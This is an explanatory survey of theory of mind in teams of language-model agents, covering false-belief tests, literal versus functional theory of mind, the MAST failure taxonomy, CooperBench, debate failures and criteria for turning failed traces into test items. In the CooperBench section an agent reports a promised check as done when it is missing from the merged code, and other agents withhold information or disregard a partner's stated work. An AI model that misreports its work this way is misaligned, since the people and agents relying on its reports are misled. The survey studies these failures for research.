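# Turning coordination failures between language-model agents into theory-of-mind tests and training signals

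## Teams of language-model agents and two senses of theory of mind

A multi-agent system built on language models divides one task among several agents, which exchange messages until they finish it or give up. Developers use such systems to write software, solve mathematics problems and operate other programs for a user. Many runs fail, and in some of them one agent acts without considering what another knows, believes or intends, even though every message arrived and every agent could do its own share of the work. Psychologists call the ability to consider these things theory of mind. Researchers have recently begun to turn these failures into tests of that ability and rewards for training it.

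### Agents, frameworks and traces

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls tools, stores intermediate results and feeds them back to the model. In use, the agent has a role, a message history and tools, and it acts in steps. It reads what has come in, produces a message or a tool call, reads the result and continues. The role is usually just text in the prompt, such as "you are the tester".

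A framework is the software that creates the agents, assigns their roles and sets who talks to whom. MetaGPT imitates a software company, in which a product manager writes requirements, an architect turns them into a design and engineers write the code. ChatDev splits design, coding and testing into short conversations between an instructor and an assistant. AutoGen lets the developer decide how the agents are organised. Every run produces a trace, the full record of messages, tool calls and outputs. Researchers read the trace to find the step where the run went wrong.

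*ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026), a small pilot study, gives an example with two agents. A Supervisor agent holds a user's account passwords. A Spotify agent needs an access token, a different kind of credential, and has asked for one. In its next action, the Supervisor ignores the request and proceeds as if a password would do. The communication was fine, and the action would have made sense if the partner had needed a password.

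Partner state is what another agent in the run knows, believes, intends or is responsible for. These mental terms are shorthand. An agent "knows" whatever is in its prompt, message history and tool outputs, and these can differ greatly between two agents in the same run.

### The false-belief test

The classic test of theory of mind is a story for children, which Wimmer and Perner published in 1983. Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in the blue cupboard. While Maxi is out playing, his mother moves the chocolate to the green cupboard. Children must then say where Maxi will look for it when he comes home. To answer correctly, they must distinguish where the chocolate is from where Maxi thinks it is. Van Duijn and colleagues report that none of the three- to four-year-olds in the original sample correctly pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and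 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. The Sally-Anne test, which is more common in work on language models, has the same structure.

Language models began to pass such tests around 2023. In Kosinski's comparison of eleven models, GPT-4 solved 75% of the false-belief tasks, about the level of a six-year-old. Critics replied that the stories and their answers are all over the internet, and so in the training data. They also changed the stories slightly. Ullman made an opaque bag transparent, so that the character could see what was in it, and GPT-3.5 still gave the answer to the original version. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes, however, that a model that has learned about the world only through language has never seen a transparent bag. Its error may therefore come from misunderstanding what transparency implies rather than from misunderstanding belief.

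Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, explain why passing a theory-of-mind test is weaker evidence of the ability in a language model than in a child. They use the example of the mirror test, in which a child with a red dot on the forehead looks into a mirror and reaches for the dot. An engineer could program a robot to pass by raising its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view, but its success would show neither that it recognises itself nor that the test is worthless for children. Inferring an ability from a test score requires assumptions about how the subject arrives at its answers, and assumptions that are reasonable for children may be false for a language model.

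Even if a model genuinely passed the Maxi test, a second gap would remain, and it matters more for teams. Whoever answers the Maxi question is outside the story and has no decision to make. This hardly matters with people, because someone who can say where Maxi will look can normally also act on it, for example by waiting for him at the right cupboard. A language model that answers correctly may not be able to act on the answer. In a running team, no one asks the question either. The Supervisor agent has to produce the next step without ever being prompted, "What does the Spotify agent need?"

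### Literal and functional theory of mind

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, ICML 2025) gives the two abilities separate names and formulas. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict a partner's behaviour, or report the partner's state, when asked. Functional theory of mind is the ability to choose actions that suit one's actual partner.

Suppose agent $i$ interacts with a partner, written $-i$, for $T$ steps. The partner takes the actions $a_1^{-i},\dots,a_T^{-i}$, and the agent's predictions of them are $\hat a_1^{-i},\dots,\hat a_T^{-i}$. The literal loss is the distance between the two sequences:

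$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Literal}}=\mathbb{D}\big(\phi(a_1^{-i},\dots,a_T^{-i}),\ \phi(\hat a_1^{-i},\dots,\hat a_T^{-i})\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{D}$ is a measure of distance, and the function $\phi$ sets the level of description. It can leave the actions as they are or translate them into goals, beliefs or emotions, so the formula also covers the false-belief test. In the experiments below, $\phi$ leaves the actions as they are, and $\mathbb{D}$ is the percentage of wrong predictions.

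Functional theory of mind has a regret, which is the reward the agent failed to earn:

$$\Delta_{\text{Functional}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_t^{i*}-r_t^{i}\big)$$

The $r_t^{i}$ are the rewards the agent received, and the $r_t^{i*}$ are those the best policy against this partner would have received. Zero regret means the agent played the best response throughout. In most realistic tasks nobody can work out the best policy, so researchers use total reward instead. This works because the best policy's total reward is fixed for a given partner, so regret depends only on the agent's total reward.

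The second formula does not include predictions, so an agent can predict perfectly and still have high regret, or have no regret without ever forming a prediction. To connect prediction and regret, Riemer and colleagues compute a third quantity, the regret of an imaginary player who always plays the best reply to the agent's predictions. If that regret is low and the agent's own regret is high, the agent had the information it needed to play well but did not use it.

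They tried this on rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The partner picks one move and repeats it for 100 rounds. The game suits the purpose because the best reply to one such partner is a poor reply to another. A player who notices the pattern wins nearly every round, while one who chooses at random averages 0 and so has a regret of 1 per round.

| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
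|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| LLAMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

LLAMA-2 70B predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but played about as well as a random player. In early trials, common open models had spread their choices roughly evenly over the three moves. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, the strategy that no opponent can exploit, but it forfeits all the available gains against a partner who never changes. The tabular learner, a classic reinforcement-learning program that keeps a table of what each move has earned, lost about eight points in the whole match, presumably while trying the wrong moves first.

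To test whether the models failed because the prediction and the move came from separate prompts, Riemer and colleagues gave a later model, LLAMA-3 70B, the partner's actual next move in the prompt. Its regret was still 0.238 per round, so prediction was not what limited the models. Telling it more firmly to maximise its reward reduced regret to 0.153, and also removing the payoff table reduced it to 0.103. The second reduction is surprising, because the table contains the information a rational player would want. The researchers think the models had trouble reasoning over long prompts.

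The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern. The distilled DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, slightly beat the tabular learner but correctly predicted barely two thirds of its partner's moves. It would have done far worse if it had followed its own predictions. Its success also didn't carry over to a partner whose moves depended on the previous round. Against that partner, its regret rose to 0.906, compared with 0.224 for the tabular learner.

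### What newer models do

LLAMA-2 dates from 2023, so its results don't show what current models can do. In simple repeated games, the gap has narrowed a great deal. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play rock-paper-scissors, with neutral letters in place of the move names, against programs of increasing sophistication. The most advanced program reasoned about what its opponent expected it to do. GPT-5 adjusted the depth of its reasoning to each opponent and outperformed the human participants.

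In the same study's inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to check. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned much less, 18.5 points per round, but matched people at 27.8 when the experimenters had it predict the employer's choice before making its own. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved under this prompt, although DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse than chance. So more accurate predictions can't be the only reason predicting first helps.

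A team rarely gets 100 rounds to learn about a partner, however. The test of Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, comes closer to the Supervisor's situation. Two copies of a model must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. (A choice that people converge on in this way, because it stands out to both, is a Schelling point.) One copy has the persona of a tailor, the other that of a surgeon, and the words are *bicycle*, *scalpel*, *fabric* and *stitches*. The right choice depends on who knows what:

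- If each knows the other's profession, *stitches* is the natural meeting point, since it belongs to both.
- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, both should choose *scalpel*. The surgeon has no basis for any other word, and the tailor has to allow for that.
- If neither knows anything about the other, only *bicycle* is neutral.

The prompts also tell each player what the other knows about this arrangement. The test covered ten such scenarios and fourteen models. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated on the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions, but struggled in the third unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge. Most of the other models coordinated only 20 to 30% of the time in the second condition, usually because the player who knew more chose a word that its partner had no reason to choose. In many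 failed games, a model described both players' knowledge correctly in its written reasoning but still chose the wrong word, which is another example of the literal-functional gap.

The contrast between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other models should be discounted somewhat. The others were small or medium-sized, apart from a lightweight version of Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged the reasoning, and Rocca and colleagues have not yet formally compared its judgements with human ones. In addition, each model played only with a copy of itself, and two copies with the same word associations may converge more easily than two different agents would.

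*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider split in real conversations from counselling, emotional support and persuasion. In one task, the model reads a piece of dialogue and picks a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or level of trust from four options. In the other, it sees only the list of mental states and picks the continuation that fits them. Depending on the type of conversation, GPT-5 scored 93 to 95% on the first task and 15 to 17% on the second, below the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro was the one exception, scoring 80 to 87% on the second task.

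A score below chance means something draws the model towards the wrong options. GPT-4o wrote those options to closely resemble the right one, and when Yadav and colleagues replaced them with continuations from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's score rose to between 62 and 95%. After the swap, a model can find the answer just by matching topics, so the higher scores don't prove that the hard items are unfair. But there is little evidence that people can solve the hard items. On 20 of them, a professional counsellor got every one right, and a second expert, one of the co-authors, scored 80%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro.

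Yadav and colleagues call the second task functional, but choosing what a speaker will say next is a prediction, so the task is literal under the definitions above. No model in DialToM acts towards a partner or faces consequences for acting badly. The benchmark shows a gap between predicting mental states from words and predicting words from mental states. Tasks in which models must act, such as those in *EnactToM* (2026), give better evidence about the step from stating to acting. On that benchmark's hard tasks, frontier models answered 45% of belief questions correctly but reliably completed none of the tasks.

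The gap varies, and its cause is still open. van Duijn and colleagues list three possible causes: the model lacks the ability, has it but does not use it unprompted, or represents the partner's state internally but does not use that representation to choose actions. They also describe a case in which models fail at both stating and acting. Language-model agents do well in Overcooked, a kitchen game where everything is visible, but most barely score in Hanabi, a card game where every move depends on what the partner knows. When asked directly about joint plans in such games, the best model answers fewer than 40% of the questions correctly, which suggests that the ability is missing. Yet GPT-4-turbo, which scores almost nothing in Hanabi unaided, reaches about half the maximum score when added steps make it reason about its partner and check its own move, so it had some of the ability but was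 not using it. Prompting an agent to consider its partner first may therefore be enough when the agent has the ability but does not use it, but will do little when the ability is missing.

### Does an agent need a model of minds?

A tabular learner beats LLAMA-2 at functional theory of mind, yet it is a table of numbers that does not represent its partner's beliefs. One could therefore object that the definition of functional theory of mind is too broad, or that what it defines should not be called theory of mind.

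Riemer and colleagues use "theory of mind" for a capability, which they think should be defined by the problem it solves and not by the method. In reinforcement learning, programs can produce the same behaviours with or without a model of their surroundings, so requiring an inner model would not exclude any behaviour. Hu and colleagues distinguish whether a system gives the same answers as people from whether it computes them in the same way. A lookup table, for example, can give correct products without containing any method of multiplication. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody treats a good score for matching people's answers as proof that a system computes them as people do.

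The behavioural definition seems the right one for a team that has to finish its work, because a run fails when an agent takes the wrong action. But it makes the design of the test matter more. The tabular learner succeeded because it had many rounds, a reward after each one and a partner who never changed. The Supervisor agent has one attempt and must use the messages so far to work out what its partner needs. A useful test therefore needs situations where neither habit nor trial and error leads to the right action, and where a different partner state would have called for a different action. It should score what the agent does, because a fluent paragraph about the partner's beliefs is weak evidence, as the failed word games show.

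Researchers can still look for the inner process. Sohail and colleagues fitted competing mathematical models to the choices in their games to see which predicted them best. One of these models was a learner that tracks only its own payoffs and never represents the opponent. Van Duijn and colleagues describe work on the internals of two small language models, in which a story character's belief could be read separately from the facts of the story, and altering that internal signal changed the answers. They know of no such experiment on agents in the middle of an interaction.

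### From failures to tests and rewards

Games give an experimenter full control, but someone has to invent them, and skill at choosing between *scalpel* and *stitches* may not carry over to a software project. Real runs already contain moments when the right action depended on a partner's state, and the trace shows what each agent had seen by then. Ishfaq and Melo propose turning those moments into questions. They start from public traces already labeled as coordination failures and keep only those where the right action depended on the partner's state. They cut each trace off at the mistaken action and ask a model what the partner knew or needed, what the acting agent should have done, or both. With a reference answer fixed in advance, the question can be used as a test item or in training, where an answer close enough to the reference earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0.

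In another of their examples, a Coder agent has to schedule a daily job in cron, a standard scheduling program, and writes the time as hours and minutes in a field that accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23. A Tester agent then checks whether the job runs on schedule. It would have been better for the Tester to check the field's format first, because the Coder's earlier output had already shown its mistaken belief about that format.

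Many failures don't involve an agent misjudging what a partner knows or believes. An agent that repeats the same tool call in a loop or mishandles the message protocol can make a run fail, and the failure may still be labeled a coordination failure.

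## What a coordination-failure label records

A failure label describes what a reader of the trace saw go wrong, but not why the agent acted as it did. The reason matters for a theory-of-mind test because two agents can make the same mistake even when only one of them has misjudged its partner.

### Building the MAST taxonomy

Ishfaq and Melo took their examples of failures from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, and its public dataset. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built the taxonomy without deciding in advance which kinds of failure they would find. Six experts read 150 traces from five frameworks. Each expert spent more than 20 hours on the work because the traces averaged over 15,000 lines. They noted every faulty behaviour, compared and grouped their notes, and stopped when further traces showed nothing new. Three annotators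 then labeled small batches of traces independently, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions until they mostly agreed.

The resulting list has 14 failure modes in three categories. FC1, "system design issues", includes repeating finished steps and not noticing that the task is complete. FC2, "inter-agent misalignment", covers failures in how agents work together. FC3, "task verification", covers stopping too early and approving faulty work.

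The dataset contains 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, too many to label by hand. OpenAI's o1 model labeled them all, using the definitions and some human-labeled examples, and people also labeled at most 210 of them. Most runs used GPT-4o or other models from the same period, including some small open ones, so the dataset is weak evidence of how often current models fail in these ways.

The frequencies also depend on which systems were included. In ChatDev, the simulated software company, o1 labeled 93 of 100 runs with CodeLlama 7B as having a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, but only 20 of 100 with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B.

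### The six modes of inter-agent misalignment

One trace can receive several labels. The percentages that Cemri and colleagues give for the 14 modes add up to 100, so they are shares of all labels and not of all runs. FC1 accounts for about 44%, FC2 for 32% and FC3 for 24%. FC2 breaks down as follows:

| FC2 mode | What happens in the trace | Share of all failure labels |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts for no good reason and may lose its progress | 2.2% |
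| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent has unclear or incomplete information and does not ask for more | 6.8% |
| Task derailment | The agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| Information withholding | An agent does not share something it has that could change another agent's decision | 0.85% |
| Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards another's information or advice, or gives it too little weight | 1.9% |
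| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons its way to one thing and does another | 13.2% |

Failing to ask, withholding and ignoring clearly involve what a partner knows or has said. These three modes make up 9.55% of all labels, or about 30% of FC2. The largest mode, reasoning-action mismatch, makes up about 41% of FC2 and by definition concerns whether an agent's actions match its own reasoning. FC2 therefore covers much more than the failures Ishfaq and Melo want, in which the right action depends on a partner's state.

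Task derailment can also have nothing to do with a partner. In one example from Cemri and colleagues, a mathematics agent is asked how much John spent at a market. It correctly calculates $4,500, but then calculates how much money he has left and gives $5,500 as its answer. The agent lost track of the question, and no agent misjudged what another knew.

The 30% is only a rough guide because the boundaries between failure modes are unclear. HyperAgent, a framework for fixing software bugs, has a Navigator agent that searches the code and reports to a Planner. In one printed example, the Navigator thinks of a possible fix but sends the Planner only some code snippets, and this is labelled as both information withholding and disobeying its role. In another, the Navigator again finds a fix in its private reasoning but reports only where the relevant code is, and this is labelled as reasoning-action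 mismatch. Some failures labelled as mismatches may therefore also be failures to tell a partner something useful. The Navigator may not have done anything wrong in either example, since its job was to find code and nobody had asked it for fixes.

### One failed login, several possible causes

The main example of information withholding comes from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. Cemri and colleagues built a team for it in which a Supervisor agent holds the user's details and a separate agent operates each app. The phone app requires usernames in a particular format, which the Phone Agent can look up in the app's documentation. The Phone Agent does not tell the Supervisor about the format, and the Supervisor does not ask. The logins fail repeatedly, and the team fails the task.

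It is tempting to conclude that the Phone Agent failed to consider what the Supervisor knew. But a run of failed logins like this one could come about in several ways:

- The Phone Agent has the format in its context and does not consider that the Supervisor lacks it.
- The Phone Agent has read the format, but that part of its history has since dropped out of its context.
- The Phone Agent has never looked the format up and has nothing to pass on.
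- The Phone Agent mentions the format, and the Supervisor ignores the message.
- The prompts do not make either agent responsible for checking login requirements.

Only the first is clearly a failure to think about a partner's knowledge. Cemri and colleagues also note that information may be missing because an agent withheld it, ignored input or lost context, and lost context belongs to FC1. This is one reason they split the categories into fine modes. But even the fine label "information withholding" would fit both an agent that never considered its partner and one that wrongly assumed its partner had read the same documentation. In this example the Supervisor could also have prevented the failure by asking, so it isn't obvious which agent to test.

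Another printed example, labelled "fail to ask for clarification", appears to be the case of the Supervisor and the Spotify agent from the previous section. In the trace, the Supervisor answers the request by saying that it needs to get the token, then calls a function that lists the account passwords. This suggests that it had registered what its partner needed but may have been wrong about where to find it, which would be a mistake about a tool rather than about another agent.

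A label also doesn't show that the behaviour made the run fail. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT and found labels in both. Information withholding appeared only in the failed runs, which suggests that it is harmful. Failure to ask for clarification made up a larger share of the labels in successful runs than in failed ones (10% against 5% in ChatDev, and 8.3% against 5.6% in MetaGPT). These percentages are probably based on very few labels, since every percentage for ChatDev's successful runs is a multiple of ten, so the comparison can't show which failure modes are harmless.

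### Theory of mind or system design?

Cemri and colleagues nevertheless read FC2 as a sign of "the collapse of 'theory of mind'", in which agents fail to model what other agents need to know. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol give messages and tool calls a common format, but these failures also occur between agents that share a framework and talk in ordinary language. The researchers therefore conclude that better protocols won't be enough and that agents need more "social reasoning".

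The argument rules out one cause but not the others listed above, because an agent can lose part of its history or misunderstand a tool while still writing good English. The researchers did not test whether the agents could have said what their partners knew, or whether they would have acted better if told.

The same paper also argues that many failures come from the way people design the systems, much as an organisation of capable people can fail because of its structure. To support this, the researchers changed ChatDev while keeping GPT-4o as the model. One change rewrote the role descriptions and made sure that only a superior could end a conversation, after they had seen the chief product officer cut off discussions with the chief executive. The other sent work back for further rounds until the chief technology officer confirmed that the reviewers' concerns had been met. (Elsewhere in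 the paper, the researchers describe this second change as an added check against the overall goal of the task.)

On a set of 32 programming tasks, the first change raised the success rate from 25.0% to 34.4% and the second raised it to 40.6%, which is three and five more tasks solved over the 25.0% baseline. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the gains were only 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points. In a mathematics system built with AG2 (formerly AutoGen), a better prompt helped both models tested, while a new division of roles clearly helped only one.

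These gains show that a better design can prevent some failures, but not that bad design caused the original errors, because a second round of review can catch a mistake whatever its cause.

With GPT-4o in both frameworks, MetaGPT had 60 to 68% fewer FC1 and FC2 failures than ChatDev on the same kind of programming task. Because the model was the same, the difference must come from the situations in which the frameworks placed it. The model matters too, since within MetaGPT, GPT-4o had substantially fewer FC2 failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The number of FC2 labels therefore depends on both the model's abilities and the demands of its framework, so it can't serve as a score for theory of mind.

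### CooperBench: two programmers, one codebase

The traces in MAST come from systems that have managers, reviewers and fixed phases. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) removes most of that structure to test how well agents coordinate on their own. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents start with the same open-source code, and each has to add a different feature. They work on separate copies and can't see each other's changes, but they can message each other at any time. At the end, a program merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features.

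The features are small, about 52 changed lines on average, but they touch overlapping code. In 77% of the tasks, even the reference solutions conflict when written separately and merged. The researchers also wrote a joint solution for each task that passes all the tests, so every task is solvable.

For comparison, a single agent implemented both features. In the January 2026 preprint, GPT-5 succeeded on 48% of the tasks alone and 28% as a pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 47% and 26%, and MiniMax-M2 on 36% and 14%. (The preprint's text gives a rounder figure of 25% for the two best pairs.) The total work was the same in both conditions, so dividing it reduced the two better models' successes by over 40%.

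When the researchers removed the messaging tool, the pairs' success rate did not change significantly, although the agents had been spending up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Messaging did reduce merge conflicts. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in the first turn had conflicts in 29% of runs, compared with 52% for the others. But agreeing on who edits which lines is not enough. In one case, two agents did this and still failed because they never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

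To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned causes by hand:

- **Expectation (42%).** One agent has clearly said what it is doing, and the other carries on as if that work were not happening. In the example, each agent announces its changes to a shared file, and one of them then writes its code as though the other's would not be there.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent does not do what it promised. One says it will add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reports it done, but the check is missing from the merged code.
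- **Communication (26%).** The agents fail to exchange what they need. One asks which approach its partner prefers and never gets an answer.

Expectation failures are closest to the literal-functional gap described in the previous section, because the agent had information about its partner but did not act on it. They are better candidates for theory-of-mind tests than most FC2 labels. Commitment failures resemble MAST's reasoning-action mismatch, since the agent does not do what it said it would.

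Even an expectation failure has more than one possible explanation. Khatua and colleagues suspect that developers train models to distrust claims they can't check, which is sensible with a user who may be lying but harmful with a teammate working on a separate copy of the code. An agent might then understand what its partner says it has done and still refuse to rely on it. Another agent might believe its partner but fail to work out how their changes will combine. The 42% also represents only 21 runs, which the researchers classified by inferring what the agents had been thinking.

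The breakdown into 42, 32 and 26% comes from the preprint. The abstract of a version for the ICLR conference, *CooperBench: Benchmarking Cooperation in Coding Agents*, still lists incorrect expectations as a separate failure mode. In the version for the COLM conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues combine broken commitments and incorrect expectations into one failure mode. They also add a new one, which is that agents have trouble coordinating as they work through version-control tools, the software programmers use to track and combine changes. Some failures that look social may therefore come from trouble using a tool.

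The COLM version also reports that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved about three out of ten. This answers the objection that no pair could split such closely linked work. The best models still failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, so weak programming can't explain the whole gap. But human developers are better at anticipating a colleague and also have years of practice merging code, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributes.

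### Corrections that agents do not use

A team can fail even when its members have little to hide from one another. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which three to seven agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own for up to five rounds. The agents were open models of various sizes. The researchers developed a new taxonomy of failures from 3,211 failed debates, largely with the help of a language model.

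The most common specific failure, in 62.1% of the failed debates, was "persistent wrong framing after correction", where agents kept to a mistaken view of the problem after a correction, or just a competing view, had appeared. A narrower label within it, for corrections that the group ignored or barely took up, applied to about 22% of the failed debates. Premature consensus, where agents agree without checking, appeared in 59.6%. Poor information sharing, the nearest equivalent of MAST's withholding, appeared in fewer than 1%.

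The researchers also looked for errors in 500 debates that ended with the right answer, and found at least one in 91% of them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, but persistent wrong framing appeared in only 8% of the successful debates and 60% of the failed ones. They conclude that success depends on whether a group recovers from its mistakes.

Two problems make the size of that difference uncertain. A group that reaches the right answer has usually dropped its wrong framing by then, so the label partly repeats the outcome. Also, the model that labeled the failed debates was told that they had failed, while the one that labeled the successful debates was not told how they had ended.

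An agent that does not act on a correction may have ignored its partner, or it may have considered the correction and found it unconvincing. Evidence helped most in these debates. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, giving agents access to relevant texts cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% and made both wrong framing and premature consensus rarer. The agents did not need more insight into their partners to improve. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly change the failure rate. Pitre and colleagues warn against treating their labels as definitive explanations, since most failed debates have several interacting causes.

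### Four stages of a failed conversation

In *CooperBench* the programming is hard enough to cause failures of its own. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, used 32 kinds of small puzzle that a single agent can usually solve, such as finding a path or satisfying a list of constraints. They gave each of two agents part of the puzzle, so that neither could find the answer without the other. For a model $M$ and a task $T$, the collaboration tax is the score that the pair loses:

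$$\text{tax}(M,T)=S_{\text{alone}}(M,T)-S_{\text{pair}}(M,T)$$

Here $S_{\text{alone}}$ is the average score of one copy of the model that sees the whole puzzle, and $S_{\text{pair}}$ is the average score of two copies that each see a part and exchange messages. Scores run from 0 to 1. The single copy gets one chance to revise its answer, because partners in a conversation get several.

Across eleven models, the more capable ones lost less of their solo score when working together, while the weakest lost roughly half. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.93, compared with only 0.35 for two copies of GPT-4.1-nano. Strong models thus coordinate quite well on puzzles of this size, so their results in *CooperBench* look less like evidence of a general inability to work with others.

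From 700 descriptions of failed conversations, Sun and colleagues derived four stages at which a pair can go wrong:

1. **Grounding.** An agent states something that appears in neither agent's part of the puzzle.
2. **Querying.** Neither agent asks the other for a specific missing fact.
3. **Integration.** The pair settles on an answer without first putting the facts from both parts together.
4. **Re-derivation.** The agent that receives a proposed answer accepts it without working it through again.

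In most failed conversations, at least two stages went wrong. Querying is the stage most clearly connected to a partner's knowledge, because an agent must notice that it lacks a fact and that its partner may have it. An agent can invent a fact or leave an answer unchecked out of carelessness alone.

The researchers then added four instructions to the prompt, one for each stage. Together these recovered about 38% of the tax, with no change to the models. Leaving out one instruction at a time gave a rough idea of how much each contributed:

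| Instructions in the prompt | Share of the tax recovered |
|---|---|
| All four | 38.3% |
| Without grounding | 27.7% |
| Without querying | 18.4% |
| Without integration | 36.3% |
| Without re-derivation | 9.9% |

Missing integration had been the best single predictor of a large tax, yet removing the integration instruction made almost no difference. Each figure is uncertain by 13 to 15 percentage points either way, and the other three instructions may have led agents to combine their facts anyway. Still, a reader of the traces would most readily have blamed integration, while an instruction for a different stage helped most.

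The bottleneck also varied with the type of puzzle. Removing the querying instruction did the most harm on constraint puzzles, where the share recovered fell from 52.5% to 28.2%. On path-finding and other spatial puzzles, the re-derivation instruction mattered most. Even the gain from querying is ambiguous evidence of theory of mind, because an agent told to ask its partner for facts can do so without working out what the partner knows.

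## Criteria for a clean test of theory of mind

To find the failures in which one agent overlooked another's state, someone has to read the labeled traces again with that narrower question in mind. Ishfaq and Melo did this for traces in the MAST dataset that have an FC2 label. They turned a trace into a test item only if it met all four of these criteria:

- (a) A reader can identify what a peer agent knows, believes, intends or is responsible for.
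- (b) A second agent does not correctly take this into account when it acts.
- (c) The trace shows which action would have been better coordinated.
- (d) Someone can write a reasonably clear question about the case, along with its answer.

### What each criterion excludes

Criterion (a) excludes runs with no partner to reason about. In AG2's mathematics system, for example, an assistant writes Python code, and the other agent only runs the code and returns the output. The assistant can predict that output from the code and the state of the Python session, such as the variables defined so far. A language-model partner's knowledge is also just stored information, the contents of its context, but to predict that partner, the assistant has to work out how the partner will interpret everything it has read.

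Criterion (b) excludes failures that have nothing to do with a partner, such as when the mathematics agent in the previous section worked out $4,500 and then answered $5,500. This criterion is the hardest to apply because a trace shows what an agent did but not always what it took into account. The word "correctly" means the criterion covers both an agent that never considered its partner and one that misjudged it. It is unclear whether the criterion also covers an agent that understood its partner but chose not to rely on it, which Khatua and colleagues suspect happens between their programming agents.

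Criterion (c) excludes traces where something clearly went wrong but the remedy is unclear. In the failed phone logins from the previous section, we can't say that the Phone Agent should have passed on the username format unless the trace shows that it had read it. Hindsight may bias whoever applies the criterion or writes the reference answer, because they can see how the run ended, while the model answering the item can't see the later turns.

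Criterion (d) excludes cases with several defensible answers. The phone logins would be a problem here too, because either agent could have prevented the failure. A question about "the right action" would have to specify which agent's action.

### The four codes

Each trace receives one of four codes. CLEAN means the trace meets all four criteria. STRUCTURAL MISMATCH means it fails (a). AMBIGUOUS means there is a partner, but either the trace supports several incompatible readings equally well or another cause of the failure makes it hard to ask a clear question about the partner.

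By elimination, the last code, NOT CONVERTIBLE, covers traces that have a partner but fail (b), (c) or (d) for a reason other than ambiguity. Ishfaq and Melo do not define it separately. In a trial on 18 traces, the two raters disagreed only once (kappa 0.92), over whether a trace was AMBIGUOUS or NOT CONVERTIBLE.

### How many failures pass

Ishfaq and Melo counted 423 FC2 traces in the part of the dataset they reserved for training, and 258 of them (61%) came from AG2's mathematics runs. All eight of the AG2 traces in the trial were structural mismatches, so the researchers set the whole group aside without coding the rest. The mismatch comes from the system's design, which always pairs the assistant with a code runner, so eight traces are stronger evidence about the 258 than such a small sample would normally be.

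They then coded 242 traces from other frameworks:

| Framework and model | CLEAN | NOT CONVERTIBLE | AMBIGUOUS | STRUCTURAL MISMATCH | All coded traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, GPT-4o | 28 | 23 | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| MetaGPT, Qwen | 4 | 25 | 2 | 0 | 31 |
| MetaGPT, Claude | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 47 |
| MetaGPT, CodeLlama | 0 | 48 | 2 | 36 | 86 |
| AppWorld, GPT-4o | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| HyperAgent, Claude | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
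| ChatDev, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Total | 39 | 146 | 21 | 36 | 242 |

The 39 CLEAN traces are 16% of those coded, or about 8% of the 500 traces when the AG2 traces are included. Ishfaq also applied the criteria alone to runs of Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents, and took 28 more items from a pool of 103 FC2 traces, for use only in evaluation.

Even the FC2 labels that clearly concern a partner poorly predict which traces will pass. In 100 MetaGPT runs with CodeLlama, Cemri and colleagues' automatic annotator found 40 in which an agent ignored another's input and 15 in which an agent failed to ask for clarification, but none of the CodeLlama traces was CLEAN. With Qwen, the annotator applied these two labels 16 times, and only four traces were CLEAN.

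The largest group, NOT CONVERTIBLE, makes up 60% of the coded traces. Ishfaq and Melo do not break it down by criterion, so it is unclear how often FC2 failures involve a misjudged partner. Such misjudgements are rare if most of these traces failed (b), but they could be common and hard to turn into questions if most failed (c) or (d).

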